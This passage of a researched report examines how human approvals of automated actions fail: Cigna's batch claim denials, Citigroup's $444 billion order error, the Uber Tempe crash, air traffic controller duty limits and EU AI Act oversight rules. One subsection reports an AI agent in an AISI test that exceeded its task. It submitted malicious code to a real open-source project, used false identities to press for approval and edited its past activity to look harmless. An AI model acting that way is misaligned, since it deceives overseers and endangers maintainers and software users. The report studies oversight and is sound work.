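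## Cases in which a recorded human approval failed or was disputed

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the errors, so they knew how many there were. When an approval goes wrong at work, investigators usually start from the harm and trace back to what the approver saw. Three of the four cases here involve kinds of automation older than AI agents: an insurer's claims software, a bank's order system and a self-driving test car. In the fourth, an AI agent asked for approval of malicious code and a person refused.

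### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx on some claims for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of illnesses for which Cigna will pay for the procedure. If it isn't, the software proposes a denial, and a company doctor, called a medical director, signs it. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

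Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

Patients received a letter with a doctor's signature. Cigna sent one to Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, denying payment for a $350 blood test as not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case individually and upheld the denial because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

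An average of 1.2 seconds per claim cannot show how a doctor handled any one claim. A doctor who studied one file in a batch of 50 for a minute and signed the other 49 unread would still average 1.2 seconds. But the average limits how many claims the doctors could have read. At an average of 1.2 seconds, 300,000 claims take 6,000 minutes, so the doctors could have spent at least a minute on at most 6,000 of them (2%).

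One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, too many to have read each one carefully. Someone who spent eight hours every weekday on these claims alone would have had less than ten seconds for each.

This evidence does not show how many denials were wrong. A doctor could correctly deny a claim without reading the file if the list was sound and the patient's plan did not cover the test. Appeals would not show the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

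Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient receives care. When patients sued, Cigna said it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. Software can check codes without a doctor, and ProPublica notes that Medicare and Medicaid have systems that automatically refuse wrongly coded claims. But those programmes do not use these systems to refuse claims on medical grounds, whereas Cigna refused van Terheyden's claim on medical grounds.

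### What the court has decided about PxDx

The patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors use the algorithm. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument. He wrote that Cigna was reading its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language.

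The ruling was a partial victory for the patients, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Drozd let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he allowed them to try again. He also dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

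At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, not whether they are true. Drozd's reasoning also depended on the wording of the plans, so it does not set a minimum time for review or a general test of what counts as a human decision. The reasoning still suggests that an organisation takes a legal risk if it promises customers that a person will decide and then has that person sign whatever the software proposes.

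By August 2026, two of the six patients named in the 2024 complaint were still pursuing the case. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asked for written arguments over whether the patients can sue as a class to run from 29 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. On that timetable, no court will decide before 2027 whether the doctors' signatures amounted to the review that the plans promised.

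### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both fined Citigroup's London trading company two years later. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes three points at which the trader could have caught the mistake:

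| Screen | What it showed | What the trader did |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | A value of −58,000,000 in the field the trader checked | Clicked "Execute" |
| Trade limit warning | 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling | Clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all |
| Final confirmation | 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion | Clicked "OK" |

The order screen showed the wrong value because a price feed had failed and the software had used a price of −1 instead. The trader expected to see 58 million and saw −58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

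The warning box mixed "soft" warnings, which a trader could override, with "hard" blocks, which a trader could not. The hard blocks removed 58 orders, worth $248 billion, out of 349. One soft warning concerned the order's total value, but reading it would hardly have helped. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), it was at the bottom of the list and reported only that the total could not be found for lack of market data.

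The warning box appeared at 08:56, and orders began to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40. The trader therefore spent at most 40 seconds on the warning box and the final confirmation together. To read all 711 warnings in that time, the trader would have had to read about 18 a second.

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares over almost 14 minutes before the trader noticed an unexpected position in another system and cancelled the order. By then, an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

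### Why a better warning box might not have been enough

The FCA found the warning box poorly designed, and the PRA criticised how easily traders could click through it. The final confirmation had neither fault. It was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, but the trader approved it, perhaps because the order screen had already seemed to confirm the right amount.

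Habit may also have contributed. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, a trader explained that the limit warning came up frequently because of problems with data and price limits. Doctors also get frequent drug alerts. A few months before the November error, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft warnings were appropriate. They warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market.

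Both regulators put more weight on a missing limit than on the trader's carelessness. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of an order, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole order, regardless of how closely the trader was paying attention. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the error. But an order sixty times the intended size would still be under $4 billion, so catching smaller mistakes depends on other limits and on the trader.

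Having more people monitor the orders did not help that day. The team that normally monitored them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk spent part of the time calling colleagues and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team raised the alarm by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

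The FCA fined the company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA described the trader's mistake as the immediate cause but based its penalty on years of weak controls, which it had repeatedly warned the company about.

Unlike most people who approve an agent's actions, the trader knew the right amount beforehand. A finance manager looking at an invoice for $48,200 may have no figure to compare it with.

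### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed, so the operator was monitoring the system rather than approving its actions.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, both in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. After that delay, it sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

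The alert came too late to help, so the operator could have responded in time only by watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

Uber had a detailed record of the operator's attention. A camera inside the car showed that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records from a video service showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator told investigators about using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input.

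Requirements for rest and training would not have prevented this. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The operator had had seven hours available for sleep, was about two and a half hours into the shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had covered the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber also limited driving to ten hours, required a break after at most four and a half hours, and banned phone use.

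The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little attention to a system that rarely fails. Such complacency may explain why watching television at the wheel seemed safe. The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so the operator, unlike Mackworth's observers, did not start the watch attentively and then tire of it.

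### Uber's supervision of the operator

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at the company had watched this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given the operator a reward for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

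About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one. It reasoned that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone, and the change let it put more cars on the road. A second person would have seen the television show and, in the NTSB's view, would also have been another chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

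The car, a Volvo, also had automatic emergency braking that did not depend on anyone's attention, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking on, put a second person back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

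### A malicious contribution that a reviewer refused

A human reviewer was more successful in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent went beyond its task and submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. The project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

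The maintainer had a harder job than most approvers in one respect, because the agent seeking approval was trying to deceive the maintainer. It used false identities to press for approval and, when someone publicly challenged the code, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An approver who relies on a request's history therefore needs a copy that the agent cannot change.

The maintainer also had help from a student outside the project, who warned about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The student was a source independent of the agent, like the phone number in the finance manager's signed contract. A contribution to an open-source project also normally waits until the maintainer decides, so there was time for a warning to arrive, whereas Uber's operator had a few seconds.

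This is good evidence that a person can stop a harmful agent action, but it would be a mistake to rely on a person doing so again. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### What case reports can and cannot show

Investigations are a good way to learn how an approval fails. They can uncover causes that a researcher designing an experiment would be unlikely to think of, such as a failed price feed that happened to display the number a trader expected. Investigators can also compare a person's account with the records, as the NTSB did with the tablet, and find safeguards that a company had removed or never installed.

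The cases also show who gets blamed, although that depends partly on who investigates. The FCA and PRA, which supervise firms, fined a firm. The patients sued the insurer that had made them a promise, not the doctors who signed the letters. The NTSB, which investigates to prevent accidents rather than assign fault, named the operator's distraction first and the company's failings second. In all three failures, the criticism extended to the people who had designed or supervised the approver's job. That is not enough to settle how to divide responsibility between an approver and an employer, which a later section considers.

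Case reports cannot show how often approvals fail. Investigators examined the London and Tempe cases because something had gone badly wrong, and reporters learned about PxDx from internal documents and former employees. A trader who notices a wrong total and clicks "Cancel all" does not prompt an investigation, and neither do most maintainers who reject bad code. AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs, but that measures how often the agents misbehaved in that test, not how often people stop them.

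An organisation that checks its own approvers can still fail to record how often they break its rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video and found 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so it could not work out what proportion of the operators it had checked broke the rule.

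## Duty limits for air traffic controllers and comparable jobs

Duty limits are meant for people like the engineer in the first section, in the seventeenth hour of a shift. A duty limit would not have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe, because the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Air traffic controllers have worked under detailed duty limits for decades. Some of those limits come from measurements of how much controllers sleep, and others from what employers and unions could agree on. An organisation that copied them for its approvers would be adopting the negotiated limits along with those based on sleep measurements.

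### How the rules are built

Duty rules for air traffic controllers address several causes of fatigue separately. A limit on shift length stops controllers from working after too many hours awake. A limit on time at the radar screen or tower position gives them a break before their attention lapses. The minimum rest between shifts has to allow time for commuting and meals as well as sleep. Night shifts have their own rules because people are least alert in the early morning hours and sleep badly during the day. A limit on consecutive working days stops lost sleep from building up.

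The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs and regulates air traffic control in the United States. Its limits are in the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, apart from a temporary change for 2026. The American figure for time at the post comes from an expert panel's 2024 report to the FAA. The British limits come from the *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021), issued by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). EU law sets no numerical limits but requires each air traffic service to set eight of its own. The *Action Plan on ATCO Fatigue* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), attributes the lack of numbers to a lack of consensus when officials drafted the rules. The EU column therefore gives the average limits that services had set by 2023, first for control centres and then for airport towers.

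| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | European Union (averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shift | 10 hours of operational work | 10 hours; 8 to 9.5 for early, morning and night shifts | 9.2 / 10.5 hours |
| Longest time at the post | 2 hours, then a break | 2 hours, then 30 minutes' break; up to 4 hours when traffic is light | 90 / 154 minutes |
| Shortest rest between shifts | 10 hours | 12 hours | 11.6 / 12.0 hours |
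| Rest before a midnight shift | 10 hours in 2026, otherwise 12 | 12 hours | No separate figure |
| Rest after a night shift | 12 hours | 54 hours | 22.5 / 17.8 hours |
| Night shifts | At most four 10-hour midnight shifts in six days | At most 2 in a row | 2.3 / 2.9 in a row |
| Consecutive days | 6 shifts without a day off | 6 days or 50 hours, then 60 hours off | 5.9 / 5.8 days |

Under the UK CAA's *CAA Policy on Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021), the British limits are not binding. A service can propose its own limits for the CAA to approve, but it does not have to supply scientific evidence if it adopts the CAA's figures. A service that exceeds its own limits at short notice must report it to the CAA within 24 hours.

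Under the American rules, any work before a shift counts towards the limit of ten operational hours. A controller who spends three hours in training can then direct aircraft for only seven. If the same rule applied to approvers, an engineer who had been writing code for nine hours could approve an agent's changes for only one hour.

A schedule doesn't show how well a controller has slept, so the rules also depend on controllers to report their own condition. British controllers must not work if they doubt that they can do so safely, and must tell their employer immediately, according to the UK CAA's *Fatigue in air traffic management*. American controllers who declare themselves too tired to control traffic can take leave or do other work, but they may face punishment if a committee decides that they knew, or should have known, about a breach of the rules. On a night shift there may also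 be nobody to take over, and the right to stop work is of little use unless the employer has a replacement available.

### A schedule that left three hours for sleep

After American controllers fell asleep on duty in 2011, the FAA stopped scheduling people to work alone overnight at 27 facilities and lengthened the minimum rest between shifts to nine hours, according to PBS's *FAA controllers working exhausting schedules*. The nine-hour minimum applied only before day shifts, according to *Bulletin 1* (2016) from the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union. The minimum before a midnight shift was still eight hours.

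In December 2023, after several near accidents, FAA administrator Michael Whitaker asked three sleep scientists to examine controllers' schedules. They had ten weeks to visit facilities, interview staff and analyse the work records of more than 10,000 controllers. The FAA published their report, *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, in April 2024. In it, they urged the agency to eliminate a rotation known as the 2-2-1, or "the rattler".

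In this rotation, a controller works two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift. The shifts start progressively earlier, and the midnight shift begins on the same day that the last morning shift ends. A controller who finishes at 2 p.m. might be back at 10 p.m. This schedule fits five shifts into four days and leaves about 80 hours off afterward. In January 2024, 69% of midnight shifts followed a day shift in this way.

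The panel cited three studies of how long controllers slept in that gap:

- In 1995, 95 controllers in Miami kept sleep logs, which showed an average of 2.4 hours.
- In a survey of more than 4,000 controllers, published in 2001, the average was 3.5 hours.
- In a NASA study from 2012, it was just over 3 hours.

The Miami controllers slept about eight hours before afternoon shifts and five before morning shifts. In the 2001 survey, people who worked the rotation complained most often about the short gaps between shifts, although the long break at the end was supposed to make the rotation popular. Many said they would rather stay on the same shift for weeks or months.

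The panel also found schedules that broke the rules. In the first ten weeks of 2024, 562 morning shifts, about 1% of the total, began after less than nine hours off. One controller had 50 minutes between two eight-hour shifts. The panel treated these results as exploratory because the records did not explain the circumstances, and some of the hours may have been spent on training or office work.

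Most of the tiring schedules were within the rules. Controllers had the required eight hours off before 99.6% of the midnight shifts that followed a day shift. One controller worked on all 70 days of the period, which the policies of the time allowed, according to the panel. An organisation could likewise find almost no violations in its approvers' timesheets and still have people approving production changes at 3 a.m. after three hours' sleep.

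### Twelve hours before a midnight shift, then ten

On 19 April 2024, Whitaker ordered the FAA to give controllers at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift (*Updated Fatigue Rules*, 2024). The change was to take effect within 90 days.

NATCA objected the same day. It agreed that fatigue was a serious problem but said the FAA had not modelled the effect on facilities already short of staff, as FlightGlobal (2024) reported. Longer breaks between shifts would leave some shifts with too few controllers, and the FAA would have to fill the gaps with overtime, which could leave controllers more tired than before. Two weeks later the agency put the order on hold while the two sides talked, according to the FAA's *Fatigue Memo From COO to ATO Employees* (2024).

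The FAA and NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), signed on 19 July, kept Whitaker's 10- and 12-hour rest periods, added 12 hours off after a midnight shift and applied the limits from the 2025 schedules onwards. To address the union's objection, the FAA agreed not to require overtime on more than two consecutive sets of days off, although controllers could volunteer for a third. It also agreed to reduce traffic if longer rest left a shift short of staff. Both sides would look for alternatives to the 2-2-1 schedule, for use from 2026.

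The requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift applied for one year of schedules. In July 2025 the FAA and the union agreed to suspend it for 2026. *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (Daniels, 2025) told union members that the reasons were staffing levels and concerns about fitting the required time between shifts. FAA officials said the change would make it easier to staff facilities without undermining efforts to keep controllers rested (Vasile, *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*).

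In December 2026 controllers are therefore entitled to 10 hours off before a midnight shift and 12 hours off after it. The suspension ends on 31 December (FAA, *Basic Watch Schedules*, 2025), so the 12-hour requirement before midnight shifts will return in January unless the agency extends the suspension or changes the rule. In October the FAA and the union reached a pay agreement that includes new procedures for scheduling and tracking time (Ryan, *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, 2026).

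Requiring 12 hours off before a midnight shift, instead of 10, makes the 2-2-1 hard to schedule. Under the FAA's rules, an eight-hour day shift before an eight-hour midnight shift can start no earlier than 5:30 a.m., so it ends at 1:30 p.m. at the earliest. With 10 hours off, the controller can start again at 11:30 p.m. With 12, the earliest start is 1:30 a.m., much later than midnight shifts usually begin. In 2025 the agreement addressed this by letting controllers on flexible schedules work as little as six hours before a midnight shift, so they could finish at 11:30 a.m. and return at 11:30 p.m.

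Ten hours of rest is within the 10 to 12 that the panel suggested, but the panel also said controllers might need more rest before midnight shifts than before other shifts. The FAA and the union accepted this point in 2024, then reversed their position because of staffing, not new evidence about sleep.

### How many people a rest rule requires

The union's objection would apply to any organisation that limited approvers' hours without hiring more of them. The UK CAA gives a formula for the smallest number of controllers a unit needs:

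C = N × D / (365 − R), rounded up

N is the number of people who must come to work each day, including those who cover breaks. D is the number of days a year the unit operates, and R is the number of days a year each person is unavailable. The CAA's examples use 120 for R, to account for days off, holidays and leave.

Suppose a company wants one approver on duty at all hours, with a second on each shift to cover breaks. With three eight-hour shifts, N is 6, and the formula gives 6 × 365 / 245 = 8.9, so the company needs nine approvers, before allowing for sickness or training. A single approver cannot provide round-the-clock review under any of the rules in the table.

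The alternative is to reduce the work, as the FAA promised to do with air traffic. This should usually be easier for approvers, because a company can make its agents hold payments to new suppliers until morning, while aircraft in flight can't be held overnight.

### What studies of controllers have measured

Three sleep studies over 17 years gave similar results, which is good evidence that eight hours off before a midnight shift is too little. The studies can't show whether the right number is 10 or 12, because they measured sleep during much shorter breaks between shifts.

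Evidence that lack of sleep leads to errors in this job is weaker. In the NASA study, 18% of controllers reported an operational event, such as an error, in the previous year, and 56% of those controllers thought fatigue had contributed, though people are not reliable judges of why they made a mistake. Some of the FAA's own experiments found that controllers performed as well on the 2-2-1 as on other schedules, or better. The panel pointed out that the other schedules, which included five night shifts in a row, were also tiring.

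The most detailed measurements come from Europe. Wever, Cabon and Vrancken (2024), in *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue*, collected data on 1,414 shifts. Controllers rated their own fatigue for ten consecutive days, and the researchers checked these ratings against activity trackers, eye tracking and performance tests before and after work. Fatigue reached a critical level in 5.6% of shifts. An earlier study using the same methods put the figure for pilots at 10% to 15%, according to EASA. Wever and colleagues then estimated how different conditions changed the risk:

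| Condition | Change in risk of critical fatigue |
|---|---|
| Night shift | +253% |
| Difficult weather | +192% |
| Monotonous traffic | +120% |
| Each additional 10% of sleep debt | +80% |
| Each additional hour at the post without a break | +33% |
| Each additional consecutive working day | +27% |
| Each additional day of rest after a night shift | −43% |

Working at night adds far more risk for a controller than an extra hour without a break. If the effect of each extra hour compounds, even four extra hours would add less risk than a night shift. For approvers, this suggests that the choice of who answers requests at 3 a.m. deserves more attention than whether the daytime approver stops after 90 minutes or two hours. The figure for monotonous traffic is also relevant to repetitive approval work, such as that of a finance manager who has just approved forty ordinary invoices.

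EASA uses these estimates to calculate the risk of exceeding the average limits. It assigns the overall 5.6% to the average maximum of about six consecutive days and adds 27% for each further day:

- 7 days: 5.6% × 1.27 = 7%
- 8 days: 5.6% × 1.27² = 9%
- 10 days: 5.6% × 1.27⁴ = 15%

This calculation probably understates the risk. The 5.6% is an average over all the shifts in the study, and many of those must have come early in a run of working days, so controllers on their sixth day were probably already above that average.

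The European study measured fatigue, so it cannot show how many more mistakes controllers make with each hour at the post. Incident records do not show this either. European authorities recorded only 184 fatigue-related incidents between 2013 and 2022, none of them an accident or serious incident, and Wever and colleagues found the reports too incomplete to link to work schedules.

The FAA panel said that work this intense requires a break after 90 to 120 minutes, which fits laboratory evidence that pauses slow the decline in attention. On night shifts the panel favoured sleep over caffeine or moving around, provided that controllers had time to wake up fully before returning to work. In 2010 a working group had recommended breaks of two and a half hours on midnight shifts. But the FAA's rules prohibited sleeping during any period of assigned duty, which controllers could interpret as a ban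 on napping during breaks. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (June 2026) narrowed the ban to the areas where controllers work.

### Measured limits and negotiated limits

The minimum rest between shifts has the strongest support from measurements, at least for requiring more than eight hours. The European results also support special rules for night shifts and longer recovery after them, but they do not show that Britain's 54 hours is better than, say, 48.

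Britain's two-hour limit at the post comes from a scheme the CAA introduced in 1992 because of concerns that some controllers were working excessive hours. When EU law began to require each service to choose limits on scientific grounds, the CAA kept the old figures for services that lacked the resources to do so. The European averages describe existing practice. They are associated with fairly low fatigue, but the study could not establish where a safe limit would be.

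American controllers may not combine their positions under one person for at least the first 90 minutes of a midnight shift. The panel could find no clear rationale for that number.

Negotiation can make rules more workable, because controllers know which schedules they can manage. But the panel warned that when employers and unions negotiate safety rules, commuting, family life and demand for flights compete with the need for sleep. The international federation of controllers opposes averaging more than 32 hours a week of operational duty and breaks, and in support it cites European research in which reaction times gradually worsened at 40 hours (IFATCA, 2024). An organisation could reasonably negotiate limits for approvers too, as long as it records which limits are based on evidence and which are compromises.

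### Adjusting schedules to measured fatigue

Fixed duty limits are the same for everyone, regardless of how tired they are. Under fatigue risk management, employers predict and measure tiredness and change the schedule if it is too high. *Assessing Fatigue Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Air Traffic Controllers* (Vrancken, Cabon and colleagues, 2025) divides such measures into predictive, proactive and reactive ones.

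Before publishing a schedule, the employer can use a biomathematical model, which estimates alertness from shift times and the sleep people are likely to get between shifts. Once the schedule is in use, the employer can collect survey responses, sleep data or reaction-time test results. After an incident or a report of fatigue, it investigates whether the schedule contributed.

On the 2-2-1 schedule, a supervisor who applied the eight-hour rule would approve a shift from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. followed by another at 10 p.m. A model that predicted three hours' sleep in the gap would flag the second shift. EASA's *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation (FTL) Report* found that fixed limits alone were also not enough to prevent high fatigue among aircrew on night duties.

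Having a fatigue management system has not guaranteed well-rested controllers. The FAA's system had been in place for 13 years when the panel reported, yet most controllers who worked a single midnight shift were still on the 2-2-1. The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees had primary responsibility for the system, with at least 30 activities planned or under way for 2024. The panel found little sign that anyone had checked whether such activities reduced fatigue. Its example was counting educational materials without finding out whether controllers had read them.

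European services have similar problems. All the services in the study had procedures for managing fatigue, but only 40% collected sleep or fatigue data every quarter or year. Controllers' representatives told Wever and colleagues that the measures were often insufficient or ineffective. As of 2021, the CAA had not authorised any British service to use a fatigue risk management system.

Fixed limits are much easier to enforce, since anyone with a timesheet can check whether a controller had 12 hours off. They also protect tired people who would rather not admit it. The panel wanted the FAA to combine the two approaches in a single system, which seems right for approvers as well. A company with three approvers probably lacks the expertise to run a biomathematical model, but it can enforce a minimum rest period. A company that runs seeded tests could also compare detection rates by day and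 by night, or early and late in a shift. This would measure missed bad requests directly, which the European study could not do with controllers' errors.

### Pilots at night and controllers on call

Airline pilots have stricter rules than American controllers, and pilots' schedules change every month. According to the FAA panel, airlines nevertheless schedule thousands of people within the limits, often with software that includes a fatigue model. In 2024 FAA supervisors were still scheduling controllers by hand, although the agency had bought a scheduling tool for $17 million in 2010.

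The pilots' rules also distinguish between a night spent working and a night with a chance to sleep. The FAA's *14 CFR 117.27* (2012) bars pilots from working more than three duties in a row that extend into the early-morning low point of the body clock, unless the airline gives them a rest of at least two hours in suitable accommodation.

Britain's rules for controllers on call are closer to how many approvers work. An engineer who approves changes to production systems may keep a phone by the bed all night and receive one request, or none. British controllers can be on call for at most 20 hours, and time spent at work counts double. A controller called in after 10 hours can therefore work for at most five more, since those five count as 10. Controllers should not have more than two periods on call in six days. After a night on call, a controller should not start work before midday, even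 if nobody called.

An engineer can approve a request from bed, so an employer might not count the interruption as work. The engineer's timesheet would then show a full night's rest before the morning shift, even if the phone rang at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m.

### Where the comparison with controllers breaks down

British controllers need a licence with a rating valid at their own unit, and they must show that they remain competent. Simulator sessions for this purpose count as working time. Many approvers, like the new accounts clerk in the first section, face no equivalent licensing or competence requirements.

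The UK CAA says controllers should not normally carry out other tasks while they are directing aircraft. Many approvers, however, answer requests between other tasks, which makes "time at the post" hard to define. A finance manager who spends 30 seconds on each of 40 requests in a day spends only 20 minutes on approvals. The manager would not reach a two-hour limit, even if the last request came at the end of a ten-hour day spent closing the month's accounts.

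Controllers handle live traffic, so they need someone to relieve them before they can take a break. An approver can usually stop without relief because requests can wait. A strict limit on time at the post is therefore less necessary for approvers, but a minimum rest between shifts would still matter, because a short break will not make up for a night of only three hours' sleep.

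## What the law asks of people who oversee AI

Unlike the duty rules for air traffic controllers, laws on overseeing AI contain almost no numerical requirements. They describe in general terms what the overseer should know and be able to do. Many also apply only to particular uses of AI or to decisions about individuals, such as loans and job applications, and most do not cover a case like a forged supplier invoice.

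### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

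- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Most of these requirements concern comprehension and the power to refuse. The item on automation bias comes closest to requiring attention to each case, but it requires only awareness, which may not change what people do. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

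Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, but not to ensure that it happens. A provider could display the relevant facts clearly, and its customers might still never read them.

*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not define "support". A deployer could read it as including enough time and someone to take over when the overseer is tired, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

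*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to meet the duty. A chart can show that the new accounts clerk is responsible for approvals, but not that the clerk knows why a foreign bank account is suspicious.

Neither article requires anyone to measure how many bad outputs the overseers catch. A deployer could document every overseer's training and authority, and its overseers could still have a detection rate of 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

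### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

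The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each accepts 40% of false matches, 16% will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% will when exactly the same faces fool them both. Requiring them to check "separately" should help, because a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's "yes" has a reason to agree.

According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles but are not binding, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. The record would be the same whether the two people compared carefully or just clicked quickly.

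### Which approvers the Act will cover, and when

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based mainly on what they are for, rather than how much damage a single action could do. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The high-risk category also includes AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including some medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers is in neither group, so the Act would not require a competent overseer for the $48,200 Northgate payment, though it could require one for an agent that rejects a job application.

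A company that builds its own agent for a purpose such as sifting CVs can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The European Commission said in draft guidelines from May 2026 that a system that is high-risk because of its purpose remains high-risk even with a person in the loop. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* that human oversight is a condition of complying with the rules, so it cannot exempt a system from them.

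None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

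### Detecting a tired approver, or a bored one

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm, except for medical or safety reasons. This limits how an employer can check on an approver.

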